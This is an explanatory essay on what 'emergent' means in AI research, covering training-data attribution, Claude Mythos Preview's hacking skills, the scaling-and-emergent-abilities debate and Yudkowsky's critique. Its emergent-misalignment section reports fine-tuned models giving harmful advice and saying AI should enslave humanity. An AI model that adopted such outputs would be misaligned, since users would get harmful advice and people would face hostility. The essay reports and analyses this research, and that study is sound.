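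Other methods try to find the training examples that caused an output. *TRAK* (2023) describes a test of such methods. Researchers fine-tuned a language model on a set of abstracts, picked out the facts it could state only after this training, and checked whether an attribution method could find the abstracts that expressed those facts. A related technique, influence functions, estimates which examples mattered most by using the same kind of calculation that adjusts a network during training. According to Liu and colleagues, this technique works on a small scale but needs far too much computation for trillions of tokens.

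With an open model, researchers can sometimes disprove the claim that it had no training data for an ability by finding that data, but they can't yet prove the claim. For most commercial models, outsiders can't do either, although Liu and colleagues note that their tool would work on any model if the person running it had the full training data. A company that says its model was trained on nothing like a certain task could at least run such a search and publish the result.

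### "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview"

Anthropic's technical account of Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skills is more careful than some retellings. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that they "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities" and that the capabilities "emerged" from more general improvements.

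This is the "not trained for" sense, which concerns the company's aims. Carlini and colleagues do not claim that the training data lacked material on computer security. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* makes a stronger claim, that Anthropic did not train the model "on security-related tasks". If the training included repairing faulty programs, and some of the faults were security holes, the newsletter's claim would be false, though Anthropic's could still be true. Carlini and colleagues say that the same improvements made the model better at both patching and exploiting vulnerabilities.

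Like AISI, the company had been measuring such skills. A month earlier it had written that its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, was far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. In one test, the models had to turn known flaws in Firefox into working attacks. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181. Carlini and colleagues also write that these capabilities "have emerged very quickly", where "emerged" seems to mean only "arrived".

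To address the worry about memorised test questions, they asked the model to look for "zero-days", flaws that nobody has yet discovered. They argue that if it finds one, it cannot be repeating something from its training data. One flaw it found had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The program failed to check the start of a range of numbers, which was usually harmless. But the model found that a number about two billion away from the expected value would cause an arithmetic error that made the program treat the number as both too low and too high, and then crash.

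The argument seems sound as far as it goes, since no document could have described this flaw before anyone knew of it. But missing checks and arithmetic overflows are old kinds of mistake, and programmers have written about them at length. The model probably learned about such mistakes from text and then found a new case, like the chess player in a position that no game has reached. That is good evidence that the model generalised, but it isn't evidence that the skill arose without relevant data. Whether Anthropic aimed at the skill is a separate question, and outsiders have only the company's word and suspicions like Beren's to go on.

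### Emergent misalignment

Researchers call a model misaligned when its behaviour conflicts with what its developers or users want, for example when it gives harmful advice. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write computer code with security holes. The model became misaligned in other ways too, a surprising effect they named "emergent misalignment". The study appeared in *Nature* in January 2026. According to Nature Asia's *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある*, a Japanese summary from the journal's publisher, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. When the researchers asked for its philosophical views, the fine-tuned model said, for example, that AI should enslave humanity.

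Because any fine-tuning might do some damage, a model fine-tuned on harmless data is a better comparison than an unmodified one. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of four open models on medical, legal or security questions with subtly harmful answers, and other copies on harmless answers in the same subjects. They asked each copy eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and had another language model mark the answers. The copies trained on harmful answers gave misaligned answers between 16.67% and 35% of the time, compared with between 0% and 0.42%, or at most one answer in 240, for those trained on harmless answers.

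Eight questions is a small set, and Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) complain in *Position* that such small sets are common in this research. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports a broader test with 168 prompts outside the subject of the fine-tuning. The rates were 26.8% after harmful fine-tuning on medicine, 34.5% on finance and 27.3% on sports, so the effect does not depend on a few well-chosen questions.

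Gupta and colleagues found that the misalignment rate for one set of answers varied from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on which model marked them and how borderline scores were treated. They also fine-tuned a small open model on odd but innocent material. Its coherent answers were misaligned 5.88% of the time after training on unpopular tastes in art and similar subjects, and 4.52% of the time after training on toilet humour and similar themes. Some of the effect may therefore come from unusual fine-tuning of any kind, which can weaken a model's earlier safety training. The higher rates after harmful fine-tuning suggest that this isn't the whole explanation, although differences in marking make it risky to subtract one rate from another.

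It is less clear who was surprised. Nature Asia's English press release calls the misalignment "unexpected", and OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) says that narrow training "unexpectedly escalates" into unethical behaviour. Both were written after the result was known, when it is easy to misremember what you would have guessed. Predictions researchers wrote down before seeing the data, as in Steinhardt's competitions, would be much better evidence. Some of the pattern may be foreseeable now that people know about the effect. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on a question before narrow fine-tuning could help predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards.

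### Where the bad behaviour comes from

OpenAI's researchers looked for an explanation inside GPT-4o, using a second network to break down its internal activity into separate patterns. One pattern became more active after fine-tuning on wrong answers. In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, such as a war criminal or the villain of a story. Artificially strengthening the pattern in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in fine-tuned models reduced the misalignment. OpenAI concludes that the model had learned a "misaligned persona" during pretraining, from text about bad behaviour, and that fine-tuning on wrong answers made it more active.

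If this is right, the model learned the persona during pretraining, and later fine-tuning made it prominent although none of the examples included a request for it. Both senses that Rogers and Luccioni call opposites would then apply, but to different stages of training.

Vetter and colleagues tested the account further. They found similar patterns in their open models, and strengthening a single one produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time in a model that had otherwise behaved well. Because the models' pretraining data is secret, they searched a million web documents from a public collection for text that strongly activated such patterns, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning a model on those documents did not reliably make it misaligned, but fine-tuning it on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did.

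When the researchers tested the documents, the form of the text mattered as well as its subject. Anyone tracing a problematic output to training data therefore needs more evidence than a match in subject, which these documents plainly had. The experiment doesn't rule out a role for such stories in pretraining, where models see vastly more text.

The persona account also has critics. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), researchers had ordinary models answer a standard questionnaire about moral values while playing each of eight nasty characters, including a vengeful prison guard. None of the eight roles produced the same profile of answers as models fine-tuned on insecure code. The researchers think the model's usual assistant character breaks down rather than being replaced by a villain. Eight invented characters can't represent every villain in the pretraining text,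 so the question remains open.

### A plainer name

To a specialist, "emergent" in "emergent misalignment" means that the bad behaviour unexpectedly went beyond the examples in the fine-tuning data. The word doesn't refer to model size, since Vetter and colleagues cite work that reproduced the effect in models with fewer than a billion parameters. It also doesn't mean that the model turned bad on its own, since people in the original experiment deliberately trained it to write insecure code.

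OpenAI uses "emergent" even more loosely in "emergent re-alignment", its term for reversing the misalignment. Its researchers fine-tuned the model that had learned to write insecure code on 120 examples of secure code, after which it gave no misaligned answers in their test. Here "emergent" means only that the improvement spread beyond the examples, which is what "generalisation" already means.

Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) kept Betley's term in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, but OpenAI's post about the research uses a plainer name, "misalignment generalization". This is better for readers who know what generalisation means, but it implies that the fine-tuning data already contained misalignment, and Gupta and colleagues' examples of unpopular taste contained none.

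Betley and colleagues' own title in *Nature*, "Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment", avoids both problems. A short name based on it would be "broad misalignment after narrow fine-tuning", which describes what people did to the model and what happened next. This name remains accurate whether the cause is a villainous persona, the loss of earlier safety training or something else.

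## Abilities said to appear suddenly and unpredictably

According to Berti and colleagues, the definition of "emergent" that AI researchers use most comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). In that paper, Wei, Tay and colleagues call an ability emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They add that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. Scores stay near the level of random guessing until models reach a certain scale, then rise well above that level. Their examples include arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, and come from several families of models, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA and PaLM.

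This definition depends only on the scores of models of different sizes, not on whether the training data covered the task or whether the network has reorganised in the way complexity scientists look for.

### Absence, suddenness and unpredictability

The definition and the graph combine three claims, each of which can be true without the others: that smaller models lack the ability, that it appears suddenly as scale grows, and that nobody could have predicted it.

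An ability that small models lack can still appear gradually. Suppose that no model below a billion parameters can translate from Persian, and that above this size the score rises by two points with every doubling in size. After a few doublings, anyone could forecast the next increase. A sudden change can also be predictable, as when water freezes at a known temperature. The forecasters in Steinhardt's competitions underestimated how fast scores would rise, which can happen without a sudden jump or an ability that smaller models lacked.

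Wei and colleagues argue that because an emergent ability is missing from smaller models, it cannot be predicted by simply extrapolating those models' performance. This is correct for the simplest kind of extrapolation. If every small model scores zero, extending the line gives zero for the large model too. But another measurement of the same small models might have shown improvement.

Wei and colleagues also warn that the model size at which an ability appears is not fixed. On 14 tasks, a version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters did better than chance, although GPT-3, with 175 billion, did not. The researchers suggest better training data as one possible reason. Fine-tuning models to follow instructions at first seemed to help only those with at least 68 billion parameters, but other researchers soon made a similar method work at 11 billion, and then a different one at 1.3 billion.

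One of their examples, Word in Context, tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance even at its largest size, and its developers suggested that the network's design or training objective might be to blame. PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the changes that GPT-3's developers had proposed. Their diagnosis was tentative, but it is better evidence of surprise than the shape of a graph because it records what people expected.

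### No model between 13 and 175 billion

Three-digit addition is probably the best-known example. Berti and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Ganguli and colleagues in which a model with 6 billion parameters got about 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion "suddenly" got 80%.

The largest model is about thirteen times the size of the middle one, and the figures include no models between them. Models with 30, 60 and 100 billion parameters might have scored 25%, 45% and 60%, which would be a gradual improvement. Or they might all have scored about 10%, with nearly all the improvement coming above 100 billion parameters. The three reported scores are compatible with both patterns, so they don't show whether the large improvement was sudden.

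The improvement may not have sped up. The score rose by 7 percentage points over the first step and 72 over the second, but in proportion, it grew eightfold while the model roughly doubled in size, and then tenfold while the model grew thirteenfold.

Writers also disagree about the model size at which the jump occurs. Wei and colleagues say GPT-3 becomes able to add and subtract three-digit numbers at 13 billion parameters. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* puts the change at the same size, "as if with the flip of a switch". Berti and colleagues describe the 13-billion-parameter model as only slightly better than the one before it and place the leap at 175 billion. The tests may explain part of the disagreement, since the arithmetic benchmark in Wei and colleagues' graph also includes subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Still, the claim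 that the model "suddenly" learned to add is unclear unless it specifies which two models are being compared.

Gaps like this are common because large models are expensive to train. In March 2023, outside researchers could use four sizes of GPT-3 through OpenAI's paid service, and the two largest had 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters.

### Five symbols, all correct

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) raised a second objection, arguing that many of the jumps came from researchers' choice of scoring rule.

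Suppose the answer to a sum has five symbols, and a model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. Under exact-match scoring, the model gets credit only if all five are right, which happens with probability *p*⁵.

| Chance of getting each symbol right | Average number right out of five | Chance that all five are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.03% |
| 0.50 | 2.5 | 3% |
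| 0.80 | 4.0 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 4.75 | 77% |

The model improves a great deal between the first two rows, but its exact-match score rises by only three points. It improves by less than one symbol on average between the last two rows, but the score rises by 44 points. Someone who saw only the last column might conclude that the model had learned nothing for a long time and then mastered the task.

A test with too few questions to detect an ability can also make it look absent. At *p* = 0.2, the model gets about one answer in 3,000 completely right, so it will almost certainly score zero on a test of 100 questions.

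Schaeffer and colleagues connect apparent jumps in ability to the power law for the prediction penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to the correct symbol. If the penalty for each symbol is (*N*/*c*)^α, where *N* is the number of parameters, *c* is a constant and α is negative, then *p* = exp(−(*N*/*c*)^α). The exact-match score for an answer of *L* symbols is *p*^*L* = exp(−*L*(*N*/*c*)^α). This score changes smoothly with *N*, but on the usual graph it stays near zero and then rises steeply, especially for long answers.

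The addition scores fit the formula fairly well. A curve of this kind drawn through the scores at 6 and 13 billion parameters reaches about 72% at 175 billion, close to the actual 80%. One close match doesn't prove that the formula is right, but it shows that the famous scores can be explained without a sudden change.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is a simplification, because a model's errors are not independent. For example, one forgotten carry can make several digits wrong. If a model tends to get either the whole sum right or most of it wrong, its exact-match score will be higher than *p*⁵.

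"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" argues that sudden jumps in ability can come from how answers are scored. It tests this with GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When only exact matches counted as correct, performance on the longer answers rose sharply at the largest model size. Scoring the same outputs by how many symbols someone would have to add, delete or change to correct each answer made the improvement look gradual. With more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance on exact match.

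Schaeffer and colleagues also examined claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. More than 92% of the claims relied on one of two scoring rules. One is exact match, and the other gives full credit on a multiple-choice question if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option, and no credit otherwise. On a question with two options, a model can raise the probability of the right answer from 10% to 49% and still get no credit, then get full credit at 51%. When they rescored some of LaMDA's answers with a rule that uses the probabilities themselves, the jumps disappeared.

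"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" describes an experiment that deliberately produced apparent jumps in ability. Networks of several sizes were trained to recognise handwritten characters, and accuracy on single images rose steadily with size. When credit was given only for getting several images in a row right, the same networks seemed to acquire the ability abruptly.

BIG-Bench also offers many chances to find a jump by luck. It has at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring rules and about 10 families of models, which makes nearly 90,000 combinations (Schaeffer and colleagues say a million, but the product is smaller), so a few performance curves would probably look abrupt even if nothing unusual had happened.

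### Why the objection doesn't settle everything

According to Quanta Magazine, Wei has replied that for abilities like arithmetic, only the right answer matters. This is a fair point about usefulness, since a shopkeeper can't use a total with four correct digits out of five, and a program with one wrong symbol may not run. Here exact-match scoring measures what the user needs, so a steep rise in the score is a steep rise in usefulness, and "mirage" is a misleading word for it. A writer can report that rise and also say that Wei's reply doesn't show that the underlying skill changed suddenly.

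Giving partial credit also has problems, because the number of wrong symbols is a poor measure of how close an answer is to the right number. Berti and colleagues point out that a model that answers 2,724 to the sum 4,237 + 5,487 has only one digit wrong, but its answer is 7,000 below the correct total of 9,724.

Some jumps seem to survive a change of scoring rule. Wei and colleagues saw sharp rises on a few tasks, such as translating from French to English, even when the scoring gave partial credit. This evidence is weaker than it looks because partial-credit scores can still change abruptly. BLEU, a common measure of translation, counts runs of words that match a reference translation, and Schaeffer and colleagues note that it can fall to zero if no run of four words matches. A 2024 study by Du and colleagues is more convincing. According to Berti and colleagues, Du's team scored models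 by the probability they gave to the correct option and still found jumps on two large multiple-choice benchmarks. Schaeffer and colleagues also say that their paper does not rule out emergent abilities in language models.

A smooth curve drawn afterwards does not show that an ability could have been predicted. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta that the paper doesn't explain how to predict which measures will improve abruptly, or when. The 72% figure for addition, for example, depends heavily on the 6-billion model's score of 1%. If that model had scored 2%, the same calculation would have given 56% for the largest model, and if it had scored 0.5%, the result would have been 81%. A researcher who had only the two smaller models could not have known which estimate to trust, or whether the formula would hold for a much larger model.

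Publicity for the objection went further than the paper. Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), an article from the university's institute for human-centred AI, told readers not to worry about "accidentally stumbling onto" an AI with general human-like intelligence. Schaeffer said in the article that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". The experiments don't support such a broad assurance. They show that some past scores look smooth when researchers use a different measure. To see a new ability coming, people would have to choose the right measure beforehand and use it.

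### Examples in the prompt, and thresholds in training

Later research has proposed in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, as one cause of these jumps. Berti and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Lu and colleagues tested four families of models on 22 tasks. When the prompt contained no examples, the models did little better than guessing on all but two of the tasks. Lu and colleagues concluded that larger models had become better at using examples, rather than acquiring many separate new abilities. Berti and colleagues question how far this conclusion applies to more recent models. Even for the older models, the explanation does not predict when the skill of using examples will appear.

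Another explanation links sudden improvement to the prediction penalty, also called the training loss, instead of model size. Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested each one repeatedly during training. On some tasks, the models scored near chance until the loss fell below a certain value, and then improved quickly. That value was about the same for all three sizes. This would explain why a small model trained on better data can overtake a larger one, and it gives developers a measure to track during training. It doesn't explain why the improvement starts at that value.

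Loss does not fully predict a model's abilities either. In 2025, Elhady and colleagues continued training Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, on text in other languages. They trained one copy on only the new language and another on a mix that included some English. In Basque, both ended up about equally good at predicting text, but the copy trained with some English gained eight points on a benchmark within 2,000 training steps, while the other never made a similar gain. The copy trained without English had lost most of its ability to learn from examples in the prompt. So in-context learning mattered here, and the loss on Basque text did not reveal its decline.

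A different 2025 study, by Gu and colleagues, found that a model's ability to memorise facts can appear suddenly but predictably. They mixed a small set of invented biographies into a large collection of web text. If the biographies made up too small a share, the model memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Above a critical share, it learned them. The change was visible in the loss, so a harsh scoring rule could not have caused it. They also found that the minimum frequency at which a fact must appear for a model to learn it follows a power law in model size.

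### The same training, with different luck

Most graphs of this kind have only one training run at each size, but training involves chance because the weights start out random and the software shuffles the data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters by repeating the same training many times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the starting weights and the order of the data.

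Researchers trained 200 small networks at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one that did well on the longer numbers and one that did badly. The share that did well rose gradually with size. But a graph with only one network per size shows a jump if a network that did badly happens to be followed by a larger one that did well. By choosing different random seeds, the researchers could produce either a smooth line or an abrupt one.

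The ability to handle the longer numbers did appear abruptly. No network with fewer than three layers had it, but a group of three-layer networks did. Most runs succeeded only at a larger size, so someone who trained just one network at each size would probably have overestimated the minimum size needed.

The researchers also tested a real language model, Qwen2.5, with 500 million parameters. Retraining it from scratch many times would have cost too much, so they reset its last layers to random values and continued training 80 copies on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, some copies scored close to zero and others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. The copies near zero had failed to learn the format, so much of this "breakthrough" was learning to produce a valid answer at all. A version with 1.5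 billion parameters learned the format every time.

Scoring the answers by loss did not merge the groups, which counts against the idea that harsh scoring explains every jump. The experiments used tiny networks and partly reset models, though, and nobody can afford to train the largest models hundreds of times. If the largest models behave the same way, a developer might be able to forecast the probability that a training run succeeds, but not whether a particular run will.

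Berti and colleagues report that a 2025 study by Sun and Wang compared thousands of published models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transition on any of them, only gradual and sometimes wavy curves. But the models came from many developers, who used different data and methods, so the average would look gradual even if each family had jumped at a different size. The study is good evidence that there is no single size at which language models in general acquire an ability, but weaker evidence about whether any one family improves suddenly.

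### Forecasting a score before training

Whether an ability was predictable depends on how good the available forecasts were. Forecasts of a model's loss are the most reliable. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a 2025 method that uses a model's loss on one collection of text to predict the loss on another. The method makes these predictions for models trained with up to about twenty times as much computation.

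Test scores are harder to forecast. Suppose a model assigns a 30% probability to the right answer on a multiple-choice question. It is marked correct if the three wrong options have 25%, 25% and 20%, but incorrect if one of them has 40%. A forecaster must therefore predict the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the right one. In a 2024 study of five model families, Schaeffer and colleagues found that each step from raw probabilities to a final score weakened the relationship between performance and scale.

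An average can also hide changes that nearly cancel out. Wu and Lo reported in 2024 that on some benchmarks, scores on hard questions first fell and then rose as models grew, while scores on easy questions rose and then dipped. The overall score barely changed until scores on both began to rise together. Forecasting the easy and hard questions separately worked better than fitting one curve to the overall score, but Berti and colleagues note that the method relies on knowing past results.

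The survey by Berti and colleagues includes several other attempts:

- **From computation to loss to score.** Chen and colleagues first predicted the loss of a larger model and then used it to predict the model's test scores. Their relative errors were about 5% for a model with 7 billion parameters and 10% for one with 13 billion. An error of 10% means that a true score of 60% might come out as 54% or 66%.
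- **Fine-tuning small models.** Snell and colleagues fine-tuned small models on a task, which made the ability appear earlier, and used this to estimate when it would appear without fine-tuning. The method could look ahead to models at most four times as large in scale.
- **Learning from past results.** Ye and colleagues trained a predictor on a large record of BIG-Bench scores. It accounted for more than 95% of the variation when the missing scores resembled the known ones, but did worse on new combinations of models and tasks. Abilities labelled emergent were harder to predict than others, though not impossible.
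- **GPT-4.** OpenAI said in 2023 that it could anticipate the model's performance from runs with less than a ten-thousandth of the computation. It did not disclose the full method, and it acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict.

Forecasters can therefore predict scores on an existing benchmark reasonably well when the smaller models already score above chance and the larger model is not much larger, but their forecasts are much less accurate when every smaller model scores at chance. A method that can forecast up to four times the training computation would not have been enough in the addition example, where computation grew more than thirteenfold. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) still calls it uncertain whether scaling laws can predict accuracy directly.

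These methods have two further limits that matter for current models. Most forecast only the results of pretraining, not later gains. All of them also require an existing test, so they cannot forecast a skill that nobody has thought of, even if it develops smoothly.

### Steady progress, sudden attention

AI can shock the public even when it has improved steadily. The computer scientist Andrew Ng makes this point in *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI's Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*, a letter to readers of his newsletter. He writes that many people in the field saw GPT-3 as a promising step long before ChatGPT appeared, because it continued the progress of earlier models such as BERT and GPT-2. Likewise, the program AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol surprised the public but followed years of gradual improvement.

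Attention to a model can jump for reasons that have little to do with its abilities, such as a free website or a televised match. Ng mentions "social dynamics", which presumably includes people trying something because their friends have. A newspaper that reports a sudden breakthrough may therefore be mistaking a jump in attention for a jump in ability. Telling the two apart requires the test scores of earlier versions, which most new users have never seen.

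Ng then argues that harmful abilities will also grow gradually, so there will be "plenty of time to spot issues in advance". This doesn't follow from his own example. He describes a ten-digit combination lock, where the chance of getting each digit right improves slowly but the chance of getting all ten right rises sharply. If an attack likewise needs every step to succeed, people who watch only for successful attacks may get little warning. Measuring each step could give them more, but gradual improvement can still be fast, and new versions may arrive faster than anyone can test them.

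### Which word the evidence supports

"Unpredicted" and "unpredictable" are easy to confuse. An ability is unpredicted if nobody forecast it, but it is unpredictable only if the methods available at the time could not have forecast it. Showing that requires someone to have seriously tried. "Sudden" describes how quickly performance changed, whether or not anyone expected the change.

| Evidence | What it supports |
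|---|---|
| A low score for a small model and a high one for a much larger model | None of the three words, only a large difference between two models |
| Many closely spaced sizes, several runs at each, and a jump that remains with other scoring rules | "Sudden" |
| A steep rise in exact-match scores alone | "Sudden" for the ability to get the whole answer right, but not for the underlying skill |
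| A dated forecast that turned out wrong | "Unpredicted", by the people who made it |
| Repeated failures by good forecasting methods | "Unpredictable", with those methods and at that distance |
| Identical training that succeeds with some random seeds and fails with others | "Unpredictable" for a single run, though perhaps not for the average |
| A smooth curve fitted after the results are known | Evidence against "sudden", but not evidence that anyone could have forecast the result |
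| Surprise among the public | None of the three words, unless there is separate evidence about the model |

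## The argument that "emergent" is a scientific-sounding word for magic

Separating "sudden" from "unpredicted" is only worthwhile if calling an ability emergent is a testable claim. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Futility of Emergence* (2007) argues that it usually isn't. The essay compares emergence with the discredited theories of phlogiston, a substance chemists once believed burning things gave off, and vitalism, the belief that a special force animates living things.

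Yudkowsky was writing about intelligence in general, but others have since applied the charge to language models. *"Emergence" isn't an explanation, it's a prayer* criticizes researchers for using the word to link transformers to the appearance of language comprehension when they know nothing more about the link.

### Yudkowsky's argument and his two tests

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

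1. The usual definition, in which large-scale behaviour arises from the interaction of many small parts, fits almost everything.
2. Someone who deletes "emergent" from a sentence loses no prediction.
3. People who hear the word still feel that they have been given an explanation.
4. "Emergent" therefore works as "magical" once did.

Yudkowsky illustrates the first premise with a market crash. A crash is emergent by the usual definition, but so is everything larger than a quark, one of the smallest known particles. Calling the crash emergent is therefore about as helpful as saying it isn't a quark.

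His main example is the claim that intelligence is an emergent phenomenon, which he had heard too many times to count. He calls emergence "the junk food of curiosity" because people who accept the claim feel better informed but can't predict anything new about how minds behave.

He offers two tests. In the first, he deletes "emergent", so that "Human intelligence is an emergent product of neurons firing" becomes "Human intelligence is a product of neurons firing". In the second, he replaces it with "magical". Each time, he asks whether the new sentence conveys any less about the phenomenon or fits a different set of outcomes, and he expects the answer to be no.

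Yudkowsky accepts the phrase "emerges from" when a specific model follows it. Chemistry, for instance, arises from interactions between atoms, which quantum electrodynamics describes in detail. By this standard, someone who says that flocking emerges from three rules, and then lists them, has explained something. He objects when people offer the word as the whole explanation. Hempel and Oppenheim had the same worry in 1948.

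### Does the definition fit everything?

DragonGod, a contributor to the discussion site LessWrong, rejects this argument in *Reply to The Futility of Emergence*. DragonGod defines a property of a whole as emergent only if the parts lack it completely. Elementary particles have mass, so the mass of a brain isn't emergent. The claim that consciousness is an emergent property of the brain predicts that no single neuron is conscious to any degree, and one conscious neuron would refute it.

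A commenter answered that having some mass may not be emergent, but having a mass of more than a kilogram is, since a brain has that property and no neuron does. Hardly anyone would call that emergent, so the definition must leave out something people mean by the word. Another commenter suggested calling a property emergent only if it makes no sense to ask about it for the parts. This excludes weight, since we can sensibly ask what a neuron weighs. But we can also sensibly ask whether a neuron is conscious, even if the answer is no, so the new definition also excludes consciousness, the example DragonGod was defending.

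Yudkowsky seems to be right that the common definitions are too broad, but a broad statement can still inform someone who would have denied it. A commenter in *the reality of emergence* points out that many people believe a soul creates consciousness, and that some researchers have asked whether particles might be conscious. Anyone who calls consciousness emergent disagrees with both groups.

Calling something emergent can also rule out a single controlling cause. A traffic jam may come from a crash, or from hundreds of drivers who each brake a little too hard. Someone who calls a jam emergent in this sense is predicting that there was no crash. Likewise, a reader who imagines a language model as a hand-written program can learn from the word "emergent" that no programmer wrote a particular skill into it.

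### Calling quicksort "recursive"

DragonGod tries the deletion test on "recursive", a word that nobody considers mystical. Quicksort, a method for sorting a list, picks one item, moves smaller items in front of it and larger ones behind it, and then does the same to each of the two shorter lists. Programmers call it recursive because it works by applying itself to smaller cases.

Deleting "recursive" from "The quicksort algorithm is a recursive algorithm" leaves "The quicksort algorithm is an algorithm", which is true but less informative. A programmer couldn't write quicksort just from knowing that it is recursive, but someone searching for the method could ignore all the non-recursive ones. DragonGod thinks "emergent" narrows the search in the same way, by directing attention to how the parts interact, and so gives a "skeletal explanation" with the details left for later.

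The comparison shows that a word can be informative without being a full explanation, a distinction Yudkowsky's essay somewhat blurs. It also shows that the substitution test proves little by itself. Replacing "recursive" with "magical" gives "The quicksort algorithm is a magical algorithm", which is a good sentence, but that doesn't make "recursive" empty. We still have to decide whether the original sentence told the reader more.

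The comparison is weaker as a defence of how people use "emergent" in practice. Programmers agree on what "recursive" means and can read the code to check whether a procedure calls itself, but defenders of "emergent" don't agree on its meaning. In a 2009 response quoted in the discussion of DragonGod's post, Yudkowsky says that people keep telling him the word has a useful meaning, "And it's a different meaning every time." He compares this to a debate between two theologians who can both say "God" without explaining what they mean. His remedy is to make speakers give the meaning instead of the word, which works even if every meaning is respectable.

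### Levels of description

The 2009 response was to the programmer Eric Raymond, who meant something more specific by "emergent". For Raymond, calling intelligence emergent signals a belief that no possible explanation of it could refer only to neurons or groups of neurons. It would also need higher-level concepts, much as an economist needs the concept of unemployment to explain a recession.

This passes the deletion test, because "Intelligence is a product of neurons firing" doesn't imply that an explanation needs anything besides neurons. It is also close to the view of Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, who require a shorter description that still predicts what the system will do. But Raymond's claim is much harder to establish, because it covers every account anyone could give, while theirs concerns a description somebody has found.

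Whether a language model's abilities are "emergent" in Raymond's sense depends largely on what counts as an account. The full list of unit-by-unit calculations produces the model's answer, so one could call it an account that uses only units. One could also object that billions of multiplications explain nothing to a human reader. Both views have merit, so a writer who uses the word this way should identify the higher-level concepts that seem necessary and what they help to predict.

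### Not yet derived, or unknowable

Yudkowsky also complains that calling a phenomenon emergent leaves it as mysterious as before. This is fair if the speaker means that nobody can ever explain it, as Alexander did when he recommended "natural piety", but not if the speaker means only that nobody has derived it yet.

Philosophy Now's *From Birds To Brains* reports that studies have begun to show how the movements of individual starlings pass information across a flock. Here "emergent" describes something researchers are starting to explain. The same article says that consciousness may be emergent in the strong sense and defy scientific explanation. A reader who sees the word without further comment can't tell whether it means that nobody has explained something yet, which is a good reason to study it, or that nobody ever could, which leaves little reason to try.

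Whether the word satisfies people's curiosity is a psychological question, and both sides argue it mainly from personal experience. DragonGod reports no such effect. A commenter reasonably replies that others may still experience it.

The recent history of AI research counts somewhat against Yudkowsky's argument. After Wei and colleagues published their list of emergent abilities in 2022, other researchers rescored the answers, trained models of many sizes and repeated training runs with different random seeds. The label seems to have attracted curiosity, at least among specialists. Unlike the people Yudkowsky was complaining about, they had a definition to work with and graphs to argue about. Using a word as a placeholder is harmless, and even useful, if everyone can see that it stands for something not yet explained.

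### The deletion test on two sentences about AI

Removing "emergent" from the sentence "The model's talent for parody is an emergent result of training on billions of web pages" removes no claim that anyone could check. If the writer meant that no programmer wrote rules for parody, the rest of the sentence already implies it. If the writer meant to express surprise, readers can't tell who was surprised.

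The sentence "In this family of models, answering questions in Persian is an emergent ability, as Wei and colleagues define it" implies that the smaller models do about as well as random guessing while the larger ones do much better. If it said only that answering questions in Persian is "an ability", it would not imply this. Anyone with access to the models can test the claim, and it could easily be wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues, for example, found that even the smallest GPT-3 model they tested did better than chance at arithmetic once they asked it enough questions. If the sentence said "magical" instead, a tester could not work out from it which models should fail.

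The second sentence passes the test only for readers who know the definition it relies on. A newspaper reader who has never heard of Wei would get no more from it than from the sentence about parody, and might take "emergent" to mean "mysterious" in both. Writers should therefore run the test with their least informed likely reader in mind. It is often easier to write that the small models failed and the large ones succeeded.

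### Enchanted determinism

Yudkowsky worried that a word like "emergence" might stop people from asking questions. In *Enchanted Determinism*, Alexander Campolo and Kate Crawford (2020) consider who benefits when people stop asking. The title phrase is their name for a way of talking about deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) that presents the systems as magical and beyond current science, but also as accurate enough to reveal people's identities, emotions and character.

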